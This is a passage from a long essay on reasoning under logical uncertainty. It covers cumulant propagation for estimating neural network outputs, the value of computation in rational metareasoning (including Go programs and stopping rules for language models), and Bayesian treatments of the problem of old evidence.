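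Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It tracks summary statistics called cumulants through the layers. First-order cumulants are means and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
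2. At each weight matrix, work out the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials suited to normal distributions, and use it to estimate the new cumulants up to some maximum order $K$.
4. Repeat for every layer, then return the means of the final outputs.

A tiny network shows where the error comes from. Suppose two neurons receive independent standard normal values and apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.68. If it were normal, the average result after ReLU would be about 0.33. The true average is about 0.28, because the difference is far from normal: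 it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. Including fourth-order cumulants would correct part of the error. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs, and the sums are usually much closer to normal.

Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, and each run takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, for a total of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same error in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$ and shrinks no faster than some power of $n$. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. It ignores constant factors, so it doesn't give the network width at which cumulant propagation becomes faster than sampling.

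The experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The researchers averaged the results over five random networks and took the true answers from about 17 billion sample runs. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants, although the theory predicts that it would beat sampling again at greater widths.

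The method did especially well on rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling on that budget would usually produce no such event. These comparisons measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

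### Trained networks

The presumption of independence suits random weights, since the researchers drew them independently. Training changes the weights to produce particular behaviour and can make some high-order cumulants large. An algorithm that drops all cumulants above order $K$ may then miss the most important ones. ARC expects the estimator to need extra "advice" about which cumulants to track, updated after each training step.

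There is little evidence yet that this will work. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training succeeded but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with a single trained layer, using a different technique. ARC concedes in its later essay that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to be given information about structure. It has also developed estimators for permanents and for counting the solutions of logical formulas, but *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* again concerns random instances.

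### Estimates without error bars

Like probabilistic numerics, this approach estimates a fully determined quantity from partial information, often using normal distributions as the default. Cumulant propagation also passes a distribution from one stage of a computation to the next, as Hennig and colleagues wanted numerical methods to do. But that distribution describes how the network's activity varies across inputs, not uncertainty about the final average, which the algorithm returns as a single number. Wu and colleagues had to compare the estimates with billions of samples to find out how large the errors were.

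A heuristic estimator could measure spread indirectly, by estimating $Y^2$ as well as $Y$. In the square-root example, a digit equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 has a variance of 8.25. The sum of twenty independent digits therefore has a variance of 165 and a standard deviation of about 12.8. The true total of 78 is within one standard deviation of the first estimate, 90. This spread accounts only for chance, though, and a similar calculation for Fermat's equation with cubes would not have shown that the answer was wrong. The error bars of Bayesian quadrature are similarly unreliable when the prior is too smooth.

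The estimate of 1.1433 for $F$ likewise came with no sign that it was accurate to four decimal places. Showing this takes a further argument about how closely the two factors of $f$ are related. Writing $e^{-\sin^2(3x)}$ as a sum of cosine waves shows that the largest correction is about 0.00007.

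## The view that credences matter for deciding what to compute

The purpose of the estimate determines whether a further argument about $F$ is worth finding. If an engineer will approve any design for which $F$ exceeds 1, the estimate of 1.1433 is good enough, and so was the 1.2069 that quadrature gave after 13 evaluations. Researchers in rational metareasoning, the study of how to choose one's own computations, start from cases like this. They judge a credence about an unfinished calculation by how well it helps a reasoner decide what to compute.

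### Allowing for the cost of thinking

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the usual answer to Savage's question about the effort of thinking to 1968. J. E. Matheson extended information value theory from observations to calculations, so that a calculation's value is how much it improves a later decision. I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea as a way to control a chess program's search. He later called maximizing expected utility, after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation, "type II rationality".

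*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) developed the idea for medical decisions, where a delay can do more harm than a slightly inaccurate recommendation. It divided the net value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the benefit of knowing more about the patient. The inference-related value covers the drawbacks of finding out, such as the delay or a recommendation whose reasoning the physician can't follow. Calculating exact probabilities in a large network of diseases and symptoms can take impractically long, so an approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even for someone who accepts probability theory as the ideal.

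Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare four standards of rationality:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility on its information, without any delay for calculation.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind would choose the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long.
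- A metalevel rational agent chooses the best combination of calculations and action, counting the cost of the calculations.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs whichever program performs best on its hardware in the situations it will face.

Good's type II rationality is the metalevel standard, and most of the mathematics below belongs to it.

### The value of a single computation

Suppose a reasoner must choose one of several options, and $\mu_i$ is the current estimate of the value of option $i$. A computation with cost $c$ would change these estimates to $\mu_i'$, which the reasoner can't yet predict exactly. If the reasoner will choose immediately afterwards, the value of the computation is

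$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \mu_i'\Big]-\max_i\mu_i-c.$$

The first two terms give the expected gain, which is the expected value of choosing after the computation minus the value of choosing now. A computation that can't change the choice has no expected gain, however much the reasoner learns from it. This is called the myopic value of computation because it ignores any computations that might follow.

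For example, a firm can do nothing, which is worth 0, or start a project whose value depends on an unfinished calculation. The firm's credences about that value, in millions of dollars, follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. If it had to choose now, it would do nothing. If it did the calculation exactly, there is a 31 per cent chance it would find that the project is worth more than 0, and in those cases the project is worth about 0.64 on average. The expected gain from the calculation is therefore about 0.31 × 0.64, or 0.198.

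A cheaper calculation might remove only half of the variance. The revised estimate would then have a normal distribution with mean $m=-0.5$ and standard deviation $s=\sqrt{0.5}$, and the expected gain is

$$s\,\varphi(m/s)+m\,\Phi(m/s)\approx0.100,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a standard normal value below a given number. Putting $s=1$ into the same formula gives 0.198. If the exact calculation costs 0.15 and the approximate one costs 0.03, their net values are about 0.05 and 0.07. The firm does better with the approximation, as Horvitz argued.

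The same rule resolves Savage's problem about betting on a remote digit of pi. If the prize is 1 and the bettor gives each digit a credence of 1/10, a guess has an expected value of 0.1. Computing the digit guarantees a win, so the expected gain is 0.9, and computing is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Learning only whether the digit is odd would raise the chance of winning to 0.2, for a gain of 0.1.

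A logically omniscient bettor already knows the digit, so the formula gives a gain of 0. The theory can therefore guide only people whose credences are incoherent by the standard Seidenfeld and colleagues accept.

### Dividing a budget among integrals

Most decisions allow more than one computation. Hay and colleagues describe such cases as a metalevel decision process. Its state $s$ is the list of results so far. At each step the reasoner can pay $c$ for another computation, which leads to a new state $s'$, or can stop and take the option that looks best. The value of a state under the best possible policy satisfies

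$$V(s)=\max\Big\{\max_i\mu_i(s),\ \max_E\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-c\big)\Big\},$$

where $E$ ranges over the available computations. The full value of a computation is $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-c-\max_i\mu_i(s)$, which includes the benefit of every later computation that it might lead to.

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) gives an example of how later computations matter. One room contains two boxes of money and another contains five, and a person may enter only one room and take only one box. If all the boxes have the same distribution, the rooms are equally good for someone who must choose a box without looking inside. Someone who can look inside the boxes before choosing one should prefer the room with five. For example, if the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars, the best of two boxes is worth about 67 dollars on average and the best of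 five about 83.

To see how the myopic rule divides a budget, suppose the firm can start one of three projects or none. Each project's value is a separate integral, which the firm estimates by Bayesian quadrature. Each batch of evaluations halves the remaining variance of one integral and costs 0.01. With a fixed prior, the posterior variance doesn't depend on the values found, so the firm can work out a batch's expected gain before running it. The last two columns give the gains from the next batch if the first batch goes to project A and moves A's estimate down or up by 0.7, about one standard deviation of the possible change.

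| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation | Gain from first batch | Next gain if A falls to −1.2 | Next gain if A rises to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.115 |
| B | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

Project B is the most uncertain, but its estimate is so low that one batch would rarely change the firm's choice. Even learning B's exact value would gain the firm only 0.059, against 0.198 for A. Under the rule, the firm therefore starts with A. If A's estimate falls, the next batch goes to C. If it rises, A becomes the leading project, and the firm runs more batches to check that A is worth more than nothing.

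When the choice between a project and a known alternative depends on a single integral, removing more variance always increases the gain from computation. Among sets of evaluation points that take equal compute, the best is then the one that reduces the variance most, as in ordinary quadrature. Once several integrals share the same compute budget, improving the decision and reducing variance become different aims.

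### When to stop, and how the alternatives matter

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the gain from perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In Savage's bet, that gain is 0.9, so if each computation costs 0.01, the best policy performs at most 90 on average.

The actual number of simulations may have no fixed limit. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Simulated successes and failures of the uncertain option can keep cancelling out, which returns the reasoner to even odds between the two rates. If simulations take little enough computation, it is worth running another each time this happens. The best policy still stops eventually with probability 1.

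In other cases, the number of simulations has a firm limit. Suppose the reasoner compares an option with a known success rate to one whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation lowers utility by $c$, the best policy runs at most $1/(4c)-3$ simulations, which is 247 when $c = 0.001$.

Two further theorems imply that the myopic rule can stop too early but never too late. If the rule recommends a computation, the best policy also continues. If the rule recommends stopping, stopping is guaranteed to be best only if the rule would also recommend it in every state the reasoner could reach from there.

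The value of examining one option also depends on the others, even when the options are statistically independent. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and a safer one is worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the value of either reduces the payoff by 0.2. A third option has a known value. The table shows the expected net gain over choosing immediately, assuming the reasoner continues optimally.

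| Value of the known option | Examine the risky option first | Examine the safer option first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.20 |

If the known option is worth 0, bad news about the safer option doesn't immediately help, because 0.25 is still the best available estimate. If the known option is worth 1, the reasoner has something better to choose after bad news, which reverses the order. So we can't give each option a priority score based only on what the reasoner knows about that option. Such scores do exist for bandit problems, a well-known class of gambling problems in which each trial brings a real reward.

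This difference had practical consequences for programs that play the board game Go, which choose a move by simulating many random games. A popular method called UCT decided what to simulate with a rule designed for bandit problems. That rule avoids moves that look bad, even though simulating a loss takes no more computing time than simulating a win.

Hay and colleagues first compared sampling rules on artificial problems with 25 options of unknown success rate. One rule, the "blinkered" policy, looks any number of simulations ahead but considers only one option at a time. Over 1,000 trials at a wide range of costs, it lost less than all its competitors, including the myopic rule and versions of the bandit rule. In a separate test of 10,000 trials with fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 samples, the bandit rule was always considerably worse than rules based on the value of information.

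They then modified a strong Go program to choose its first simulated move by the value of information and to save unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move and 1,000 games per setting, the modified program won up to 64 per cent of its games against the UCT version. They chose the stopping threshold by trying several values in games against the same opponent. The advantage was smaller with very few simulations, when stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, when saving simulations brought little benefit.

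### Information gain and better decisions

A natural alternative is to run the computation expected to be most informative. Information theorists measure a reasoner's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin, and call the expected fall in entropy the information gain. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that this policy chooses the computation with the highest myopic value when the reasoner's only task is to report a probability distribution over the possible answers and it is penalized by $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it reported for the true answer.

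For other decisions, the two can differ by any factor. Tuisov's proof uses two independent unknown bits that the reasoner must guess. For illustration, suppose the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a wrong guess costs a cent. The second bit is 1 with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. Computing the first bit yields 1 bit of information and saves half a cent on average. Computing the second yields about 0.47 bits but saves 10 cents on average, twenty times as much.

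Savage's bet is a smaller example of the same thing. Learning whether the digit is odd provides about 30 per cent of the information in the digit, but only a ninth of the gain from learning the digit itself.

Low information does limit the gain. Tuisov proves that the myopic gain is at most $L\sqrt{I/2}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $I$ is the information gain, measured with natural logarithms. The bound assumes that the loss depends only on the choice and on the quantity that the information is about. If the largest loss is 1, a computation with an information gain of 0.0002 has a myopic gain of at most 0.01. A reasoner can therefore ignore some computations without working out exactly how they would affect the decision.

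### Stopping rules for language models

The stopping problem arises in practice when language models reason at length before answering. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a model's internal activity at intervals and estimate four probabilities: that the model would be right if it answered now, that it would be right if left to finish, that it would have a correct answer at some later point, and that its current answer matches its final one. A separate rule uses these estimates to decide whether to stop, given a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word).

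The predictions about later answers are meant to capture whether a model that is unsure of its answer is about to find a better one or is stuck, which a one-step rule would miss. The researchers trained the predictor on mathematics problems and tested it on five other mathematics benchmarks. Stopping based on its predictions reduced the number of tokens by 41 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and by 51 per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Think, with no loss of accuracy. Because the predictions don't depend on the price of a token, a change in price required a new stopping rule but no new predictor.

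Some models are much worse at dividing a budget without such help. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with visible point values and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order. On the 20-question exams, the average correlation between effort and a question's position was −0.48, while the correlation between effort and point value was only 0.11. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour the questions that offered more points for the effort.

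### Computations that are useful only together

The myopic rule gave the wrong result for project B. One batch of evaluations would bring a gain of 0.009, less than the 0.01 penalty for running it, so the rule never runs it. Two batches would bring a gain of about 0.029, more than their combined penalty of 0.02. The first batch rarely moves the estimate far enough to change the decision, but it makes the second more valuable.

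In the extreme case, neither computation has any value alone. Suppose a bet pays 1 if two programs give the same output and loses 1 if they differ, and each program is equally likely to print 0 or 1. Running one program leaves the bet at even odds, so the gain is 0. Running both gains 0.5 on average, because the reasoner can then accept the bet exactly when it wins. If each run costs 0.1, the myopic rule stops immediately, although running both programs would gain 0.3 on average after costs.

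*Learning When to Think* (2026) states the correct condition for a fixed sequence of steps. If $W_d$ is the value of stopping after $d$ steps and $F_{d+1}$ is the most that the reasoner can achieve from the next step onwards, stopping is best exactly when

$$W_d\ \ge\ F_{d+1}-c.$$

In the bet, $W_0=W_1=0$ and $W_2=0.5$. Working backwards gives $F_2=0.5$ and $F_1=0.4$. At the start, $W_0=0$ is less than $F_1-0.1=0.3$, so the reasoner should continue.

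The blinkered policy avoids this mistake when both computations concern the same option, but it can't plan across several options. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, accepted that the myopic assumption, which treats each step as if it were the last, is untenable in general. But their program for the board game Othello, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. How much the myopic rule loses in practice therefore depends on how often it misses a step's value by judging the step alone.

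### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. A reasoner that must first decide whether it is worthwhile needs another calculation at a higher level, and so on without end. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, notes that choosing computations optimally is harder than solving the original problem, because there are more states and actions to consider at each level. Perfect metareasoning may therefore do worse overall than none, while a modest amount does better than either. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies use greedy or approximate solutions.

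A reasoner can stop the regress at an arbitrary level by using a fixed rule there without asking whether it is the best. This works in practice, as the Go and Othello programs show, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner makes the best use of its time.

Russell and Subramanian respond by evaluating programs instead of individual deliberations. A program for choosing computations can be the best available for a given machine and range of situations, even if it sometimes wastes computation. Its designer can establish this beforehand, so the program doesn't have to do so each time it runs. They prove optimality for a simple class of machines and illustrate the results with an automated mail sorter.

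Designing the program also takes effort, but that effort is spread across the many decisions its users make. Callaway, Gul and colleagues tested this approach in *Learning to select computations* (2017). The full value of a computation lies between the myopic value and the value of perfect information, so they estimated it as a weighted average of such quantities, minus a cost. Their algorithm learned the weights by practice. To learn when to stop gathering evidence and make a yes-or-no prediction, it went through 500 rounds of 2,500 practice problems each. The learned rule came within 5.2 per cent of the best possible performance at every cost they tried. It did 20 per cent better on average than the myopic rule wherever the best policy made more than one observation.

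### Whether the theory presupposes its credences

Every value in the examples above depends on a credence. Tuisov acknowledges that the framework needs a prior or some other predictive model for computations that nobody has run, and that a bad model can rank them wrongly. The theory therefore can't by itself show that 1/10 is the right credence for each digit in Savage's bet. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that the digit is 7 would calculate a gain of only 0.1 from computing it, and would be correct, by their own credences, to refuse to compute it at a cost of 0.5.

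Defending a credence by an expected value that depends on it would be circular, but actual results provide an independent test. Suppose both people face the same bet at a thousand remote positions, and about a tenth of the digits are sevens. The person who always bets on 7 wins about 100, while the person with credences of 1/10 pays 500 to compute the digits and wins 1,000, a net gain of 500. The Go matches and the token savings are results of this kind. They support the methods on those problems, but a different range of problems might favour different credences.

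Overconfidence can be hard to discover because it leads a reasoner to skip the computations that would correct it. If the firm wrongly put the standard deviation of project A at 0.2 instead of 1, it would value an exact calculation at 0.0004 instead of 0.198. It would then skip the calculation, turn down the project and never learn that the error bar was too narrow.

Hay and colleagues avoided priors in Go by using upper bounds on the value of running more simulations. These bounds hold for any distribution of results between 0 and 1, but they assume that the simulations for each move are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which wasn't strictly true in their program. They also don't apply to a single remote digit of pi, where there is no sample to start from.

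The theory also assumes the rules of probability. Tuisov proves that the expected gain from a computation, leaving aside the resources it uses, is never negative, since the reasoner can always ignore the result. The proof assumes that the reasoner's current estimate is the average of the estimates it might have after the computation. Logical inductors meet a version of this condition only in the long run. A bounded reasoner whose estimates drift predictably could therefore calculate the wrong value for a computation even if its current estimates were accurate.

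Good control of effort may not need explicit credences. Ni and colleagues also tested a version of their stopping rule that used the predictor's internal representation instead of the four probabilities. When they allowed a two-point loss of accuracy on the new mathematics benchmarks, this version saved 50.3 per cent of Qwen3's tokens, compared with 48.7 per cent for the version that used the probabilities. But the representation came from a network trained to predict those outcomes, and it worked better than one from a network trained directly to decide when to stop. So learning to form credences helped, even though the final rule didn't have to use them.

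Judging credences by their effects on decisions also leaves many of them without any standard. Someone whose decisions don't depend on a remote digit of pi would lose nothing by having a credence of 0.9 that it is a 7.

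## Does a computation count as new evidence?

On all five views, a reasoner's estimates can change after a computation, but the views differ on whether the result is evidence in the way that an instrument reading is. When a computer evaluates the integrand $f(x)=\exp(-\sin^2(3x)-x^2)$ at 0.5, it returns about 0.2879, and Bayesian quadrature conditions on that number as an observation. But the programmer already had the formula, which fixed the value before the program ran. The standard account of coherence requires the programmer to have been certain of the value all along, so on that account the programmer had nothing to learn from running the program.

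### Black-box access

This conclusion doesn't apply to a reasoner with black-box access, who can use evaluations of the function but not its formula. That reasoner starts with many possible functions, and the result at 0.5 rules out those with any other value there. Someone who took full account of the formula would start with a single function, so the result would rule out nothing.

Part of this ignorance is real. To find $f(0.5)$ by hand, a person has to work out the sine of 1.5, square it, add 0.25 and take an exponential. Most people who look at the formula couldn't say whether the answer is closer to 0.2 or 0.3. But it is easy to see that the formula gives the same value at $x$ and $-x$, because squaring removes the sign. A reasoner with the Wiener prior ignores this symmetry and still treats $f(-0.5)$ as unknown after evaluating $f(0.5)$. Of the 61 evaluations in the earlier example,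 30 repeated values that the symmetry already supplied.

Treating a function as a black box therefore means not knowing its values and also choosing to ignore some of what its formula shows. This choice is often sensible, because a general-purpose routine has to accept any function a user supplies, including a simulation with thousands of lines of code.

Even the real part may not be ignorance in the usual sense. In his 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz argues that in the hardest cases people have all the information they need but can't get at it in a usable form. For example, he explained to his daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits $a$ and $b$ equals $10a+b$, or $9a+(a+b)$, and $9a$ is always divisible by 3. She already knew every step but had never put them together. On this account, evaluating $f(0.5)$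 puts information the programmer already has into a usable form.

Schwarz objects to models that represent such failures as credence in impossible situations. If a chess player makes a move because he overlooks a checkmate in two moves, Schwarz asks what a situation in which the move was safe would be like. None of the candidates seems to be what the player had in mind. We can ask the same about a state in which the formula is correct but $f(0.5)$ is 0.3. Quadrature needs no such state, because in its alternatives $f$ is a different function. Those alternatives are consistent, but the programmer knows that they are false.

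### Mercury's perihelion

Philosophers of science have a similar puzzle about evidence that scientists already possess. When Arthur Eddington's expeditions measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse, the result was new, and conditionalization explains why it raised credence in general relativity. But by 1915, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein showed that year that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists regard this as strong support for the theory, even though the observation was not new.

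Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians can't explain this support. Let $T$ be the theory and $E$ the fact about Mercury. If scientists are already certain of $E$, then

$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(T\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}=\frac{P(T)}{1}=P(T),$$

and conditioning on $E$ changes nothing. A little doubt about $E$ doesn't help much. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, proves that the change in credence can be no larger than the doubt. With a credence of 0.99 in $E$, conditioning on it can move the credence in $T$ by at most 0.01.

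Philosophers now separate two problems that Glymour's argument raises. The dynamic problem is to explain why credence in the theory rose when Einstein discovered the connection. The static problem is to explain why Mercury's orbit still supports the theory long afterwards, when physicists are certain of both the orbit and the connection.

### Learning that a theory entails a fact

Daniel Garber's reply, published in 1983, was that Einstein had learned something new after all, namely that $T$ entails $E$. A logically omniscient reasoner could not learn this. Garber therefore treated "$T$ entails $E$" as an atomic sentence, meaning one without any internal structure that the probability axioms can detect. If we call it $L$, the axioms allow any credence in $L$ from 0 to 1. One extra rule ties $L$ to its meaning:

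$$P(T\text{ and }L)=P(T\text{ and }L\text{ and }E).$$

So if $T$ is true and entails $E$, then $E$ must be true as well.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, points out that someone certain of $E$ already gives zero credence to the case where $T$ is true and $E$ false. The simpler model, in which the discovery rules out that case, would therefore leave their credences unchanged. With $L$ as a separate sentence, four cases remain. The table shows two hypothetical sets of credences in them, both held by someone certain of $E$.

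| $T$ and $L$ | $T$ without $L$ | $L$ without $T$ | Neither | Credence in $T$ | Credence in $T$ after learning $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Learning $L$ can therefore raise or lower credence in a theory. Jeffrey gives an example in which it lowers credence, where a theory of acupuncture turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift. This would count against the theory because it would suggest that the theory is inconsistent and so implies everything. Later work has mostly tried to say when learning $L$ must raise credence.

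Jeffrey's answer uses Newton's explanation of the tides. Suppose Newton was sure that his theory implied some answer to a question about the tides, but didn't know which. A true theory can't imply a false answer, so if his theory is true, it must imply the right one. Finding that it does must then raise his credence in the theory, unless he was already sure that it did. This exception covers theories made to fit, because someone who builds a theory by joining a known fact to an unrelated claim knows from the start that it implies the fact. Noticing the implication therefore adds no support.

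John Earman objected in 1992 that certainty is too much to assume. Einstein, for instance, may not have been sure beforehand that his equations would give any definite figure for Mercury. Jeffrey's paper already contains a weaker version, which he credits to John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, and Earman's own repair relies on a similar condition. Let $S$ be the claim that the theory implies some answer and $R$ the claim that it implies the right one. The weaker version assumes that the theory might imply a wrong answer, so that $P(S)>P(R)$, and that learning $S$ would not lower credence in the theory. Then

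$$P(T\text{ and }R)=P(T\text{ and }S)\ \ge\ P(T)P(S)\ >\ P(T)P(R),$$

so learning $R$ raises credence in $T$. The assumption about $S$ fails for acupuncture, as it should. Whether it held for Einstein in 1915 is a question about his conditional credences, and historians have no obvious way to answer it.

Some explanations don't involve strict entailment. In *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) therefore replace $L$ with the claim that $T$ adequately explains $E$, and add a second claim, that $T$'s best competitor adequately explains $E$. They compare credences in $T$ across the four combinations of these claims being true or false. They assume that credence in $T$ is never lower in a case where $T$ explains $E$ than in one where it doesn't, and that it is higher in most of these comparisons. These assumptions imply that learning that $T$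 explains $E$ raises credence in $T$, but they are so close to that conclusion that a critic of Bayesianism could reasonably ask for an argument for them.

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, asks what a scientist would believe without knowing $E$. His central condition is, roughly, that if $T$ were true, this scientist would expect $E$ more strongly if $T$ explained $E$ than if it didn't, while if $T$ were false, the explanatory link wouldn't affect how strongly the scientist expected $E$. Suppose the scientist has a credence of 0.2 in $T$ and, independently, 0.5 in the link. If $T$ and the link both hold, $E$ is certain, and otherwise its probability is 0.2. The credence in $T$ is then 0.43 given $E$ alone and 0.56 given both $E$ and the link.

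Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that this changes the question. The dynamic problem is about a discovery made by people who did know $E$, so a solution has to explain why their credence rose, not why an imaginary scientist's would. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues more broadly that the two 2015 proposals are "either unsound or under-motivated". Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and maintains that a classical Bayesian solution was available all along. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, suggest instead that a theory gains support as scientists become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known facts.

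### Possibilities that reasoning has not ruled out

Garber still requires certainty about everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Pettigrew describes a first-year logic student who checks Peirce's law, $((p\to q)\to p)\to p$, by drawing its truth table. The student becomes more confident as each of the four rows comes out true, which seems rational. But Garber's reasoner has to be certain of the law before drawing the first row. The truth table for a formula with 100 letters has about $10^{30}$ rows, so neither people nor computers can meet this requirement.

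In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed applying the probability axioms only to a local algebra, which is a limited collection of sentences the reasoner is considering, with the logical relations the reasoner recognizes among them. Further reasoning can enlarge or refine the collection. The proposal allows a reasoner to be ignorant of distant consequences, but truth tables can be a problem here too, since 100 unrelated sentences have $2^{100}$ combinations of truth values. Like Garber's proposal, Gaifman's also lacks the theory of decisions that Seidenfeld and colleagues asked for.

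Hacking's 1967 proposal is easier to connect with decisions. He counted a state as possible for a person until that person rules it out by observation or reasoning. Pettigrew applies this to the sure-loss argument. It would be absurd to call people irrational for choosing an option that is worse in the actual world if they couldn't have known it was worse. He thinks the same holds for an option that is worse in every logically possible world, if they haven't yet done the reasoning that would show this. On this view, people are irrational only if some alternative is better in every world they haven't ruled out.

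The resulting rule requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the true-or-false assignments in those remaining worlds. Pettigrew illustrates it with three sentences, $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $C$ is in fact "$A$ or $B$".

| What the person has worked out | Worlds left | Permitted credences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Any |
| $C$ is "$A$ or $B$" | 4 | $C$ at least as high as $A$ and as $B$, and no higher than their sum |
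| $A$ and $B$ can't both be true | 3 | $C$ equal to the sum of $A$ and $B$ |

The rule permits Savage's bettor to give 1/10 to each value of a remote digit, since ten worlds are left and the bettor's credences average over them. It doesn't permit giving 0 to all ten values. But it does permit giving 0.91 to a 7 and 0.01 to each other digit, so it explains why equal credences are allowed but not why they are better than these unequal ones.

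Sinan Dogramaci worried that such a rule might require nothing, because any logical truth could be one that somebody hasn't worked out. Pettigrew replies that the rule still requires each person to be certain of what they have established. For example, he has proved many times that "if $p$ then $q$" implies "if not $q$ then not $p$", so he must be certain of it. But he doesn't fully explain what it takes to rule a world out.

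Pettigrew also distinguishes two ways to learn a logical fact. A person may come to accept a sentence in which they already had a credence, and in that case several well-known arguments support conditionalization. Or they may eliminate worlds by reasoning, without having had a credence in any sentence that picks out those worlds, as when the person in the table realizes that $C$ means "$A$ or $B$". Some of the arguments for conditionalization don't cover this second case, because they depend on comparing the expected results of different policies, and the person can't calculate those without prior credences in the individual worlds.

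### What a quadrature method conditions on

Evaluating $f(0.5)$ is the first kind of learning. The prior already covers every possible value at 0.5 and doesn't treat any as certain, so the result is new to the method, as the eclipse was new to physicists, and the dynamic problem of old evidence doesn't arise.

The same step can also be described in Garber's terms, as learning that the formula gives 0.2879 at 0.5. The programmer is certain of the formula and that it gives exactly one value there. So each claim about the value is true exactly when the matching claim about the formula is, and conditioning on either gives the same posterior. Jeffrey's assumption that the theory implies some answer was doubtful for Einstein, but it is harmless for a formula that a computer can evaluate. Quadrature also doesn't need separate conditions on whether a discovery helps or hurts a hypothesis, because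 the covariance function determines how each value changes beliefs about the integral.

The static problem is easier too, since we can calculate what the method would output without a given observation. Removing Mercury's orbit from a physicist's beliefs is much less well defined. With 13 evaluations, the trapezoid estimate of $F$ was 1.2069. If we leave out $f(0)=1$ and keep the fitted scale, the estimate falls to 0.851 and the credence that $F$ exceeds 1 falls from about 0.90 to 0.22. So $f(0)$ strongly supports the claim that $F$ exceeds 1, even for someone who has long known its value.

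The formula itself is a harder case, because the programmer knew it before choosing the prior. A reasoner who fully conditioned on it would get $F$ immediately, and one who ignores it treats a known fact as unknown. A bounded reasoner needs a way for a known formula to partially support claims about its integral, so the problem of old evidence also arises in quadrature.

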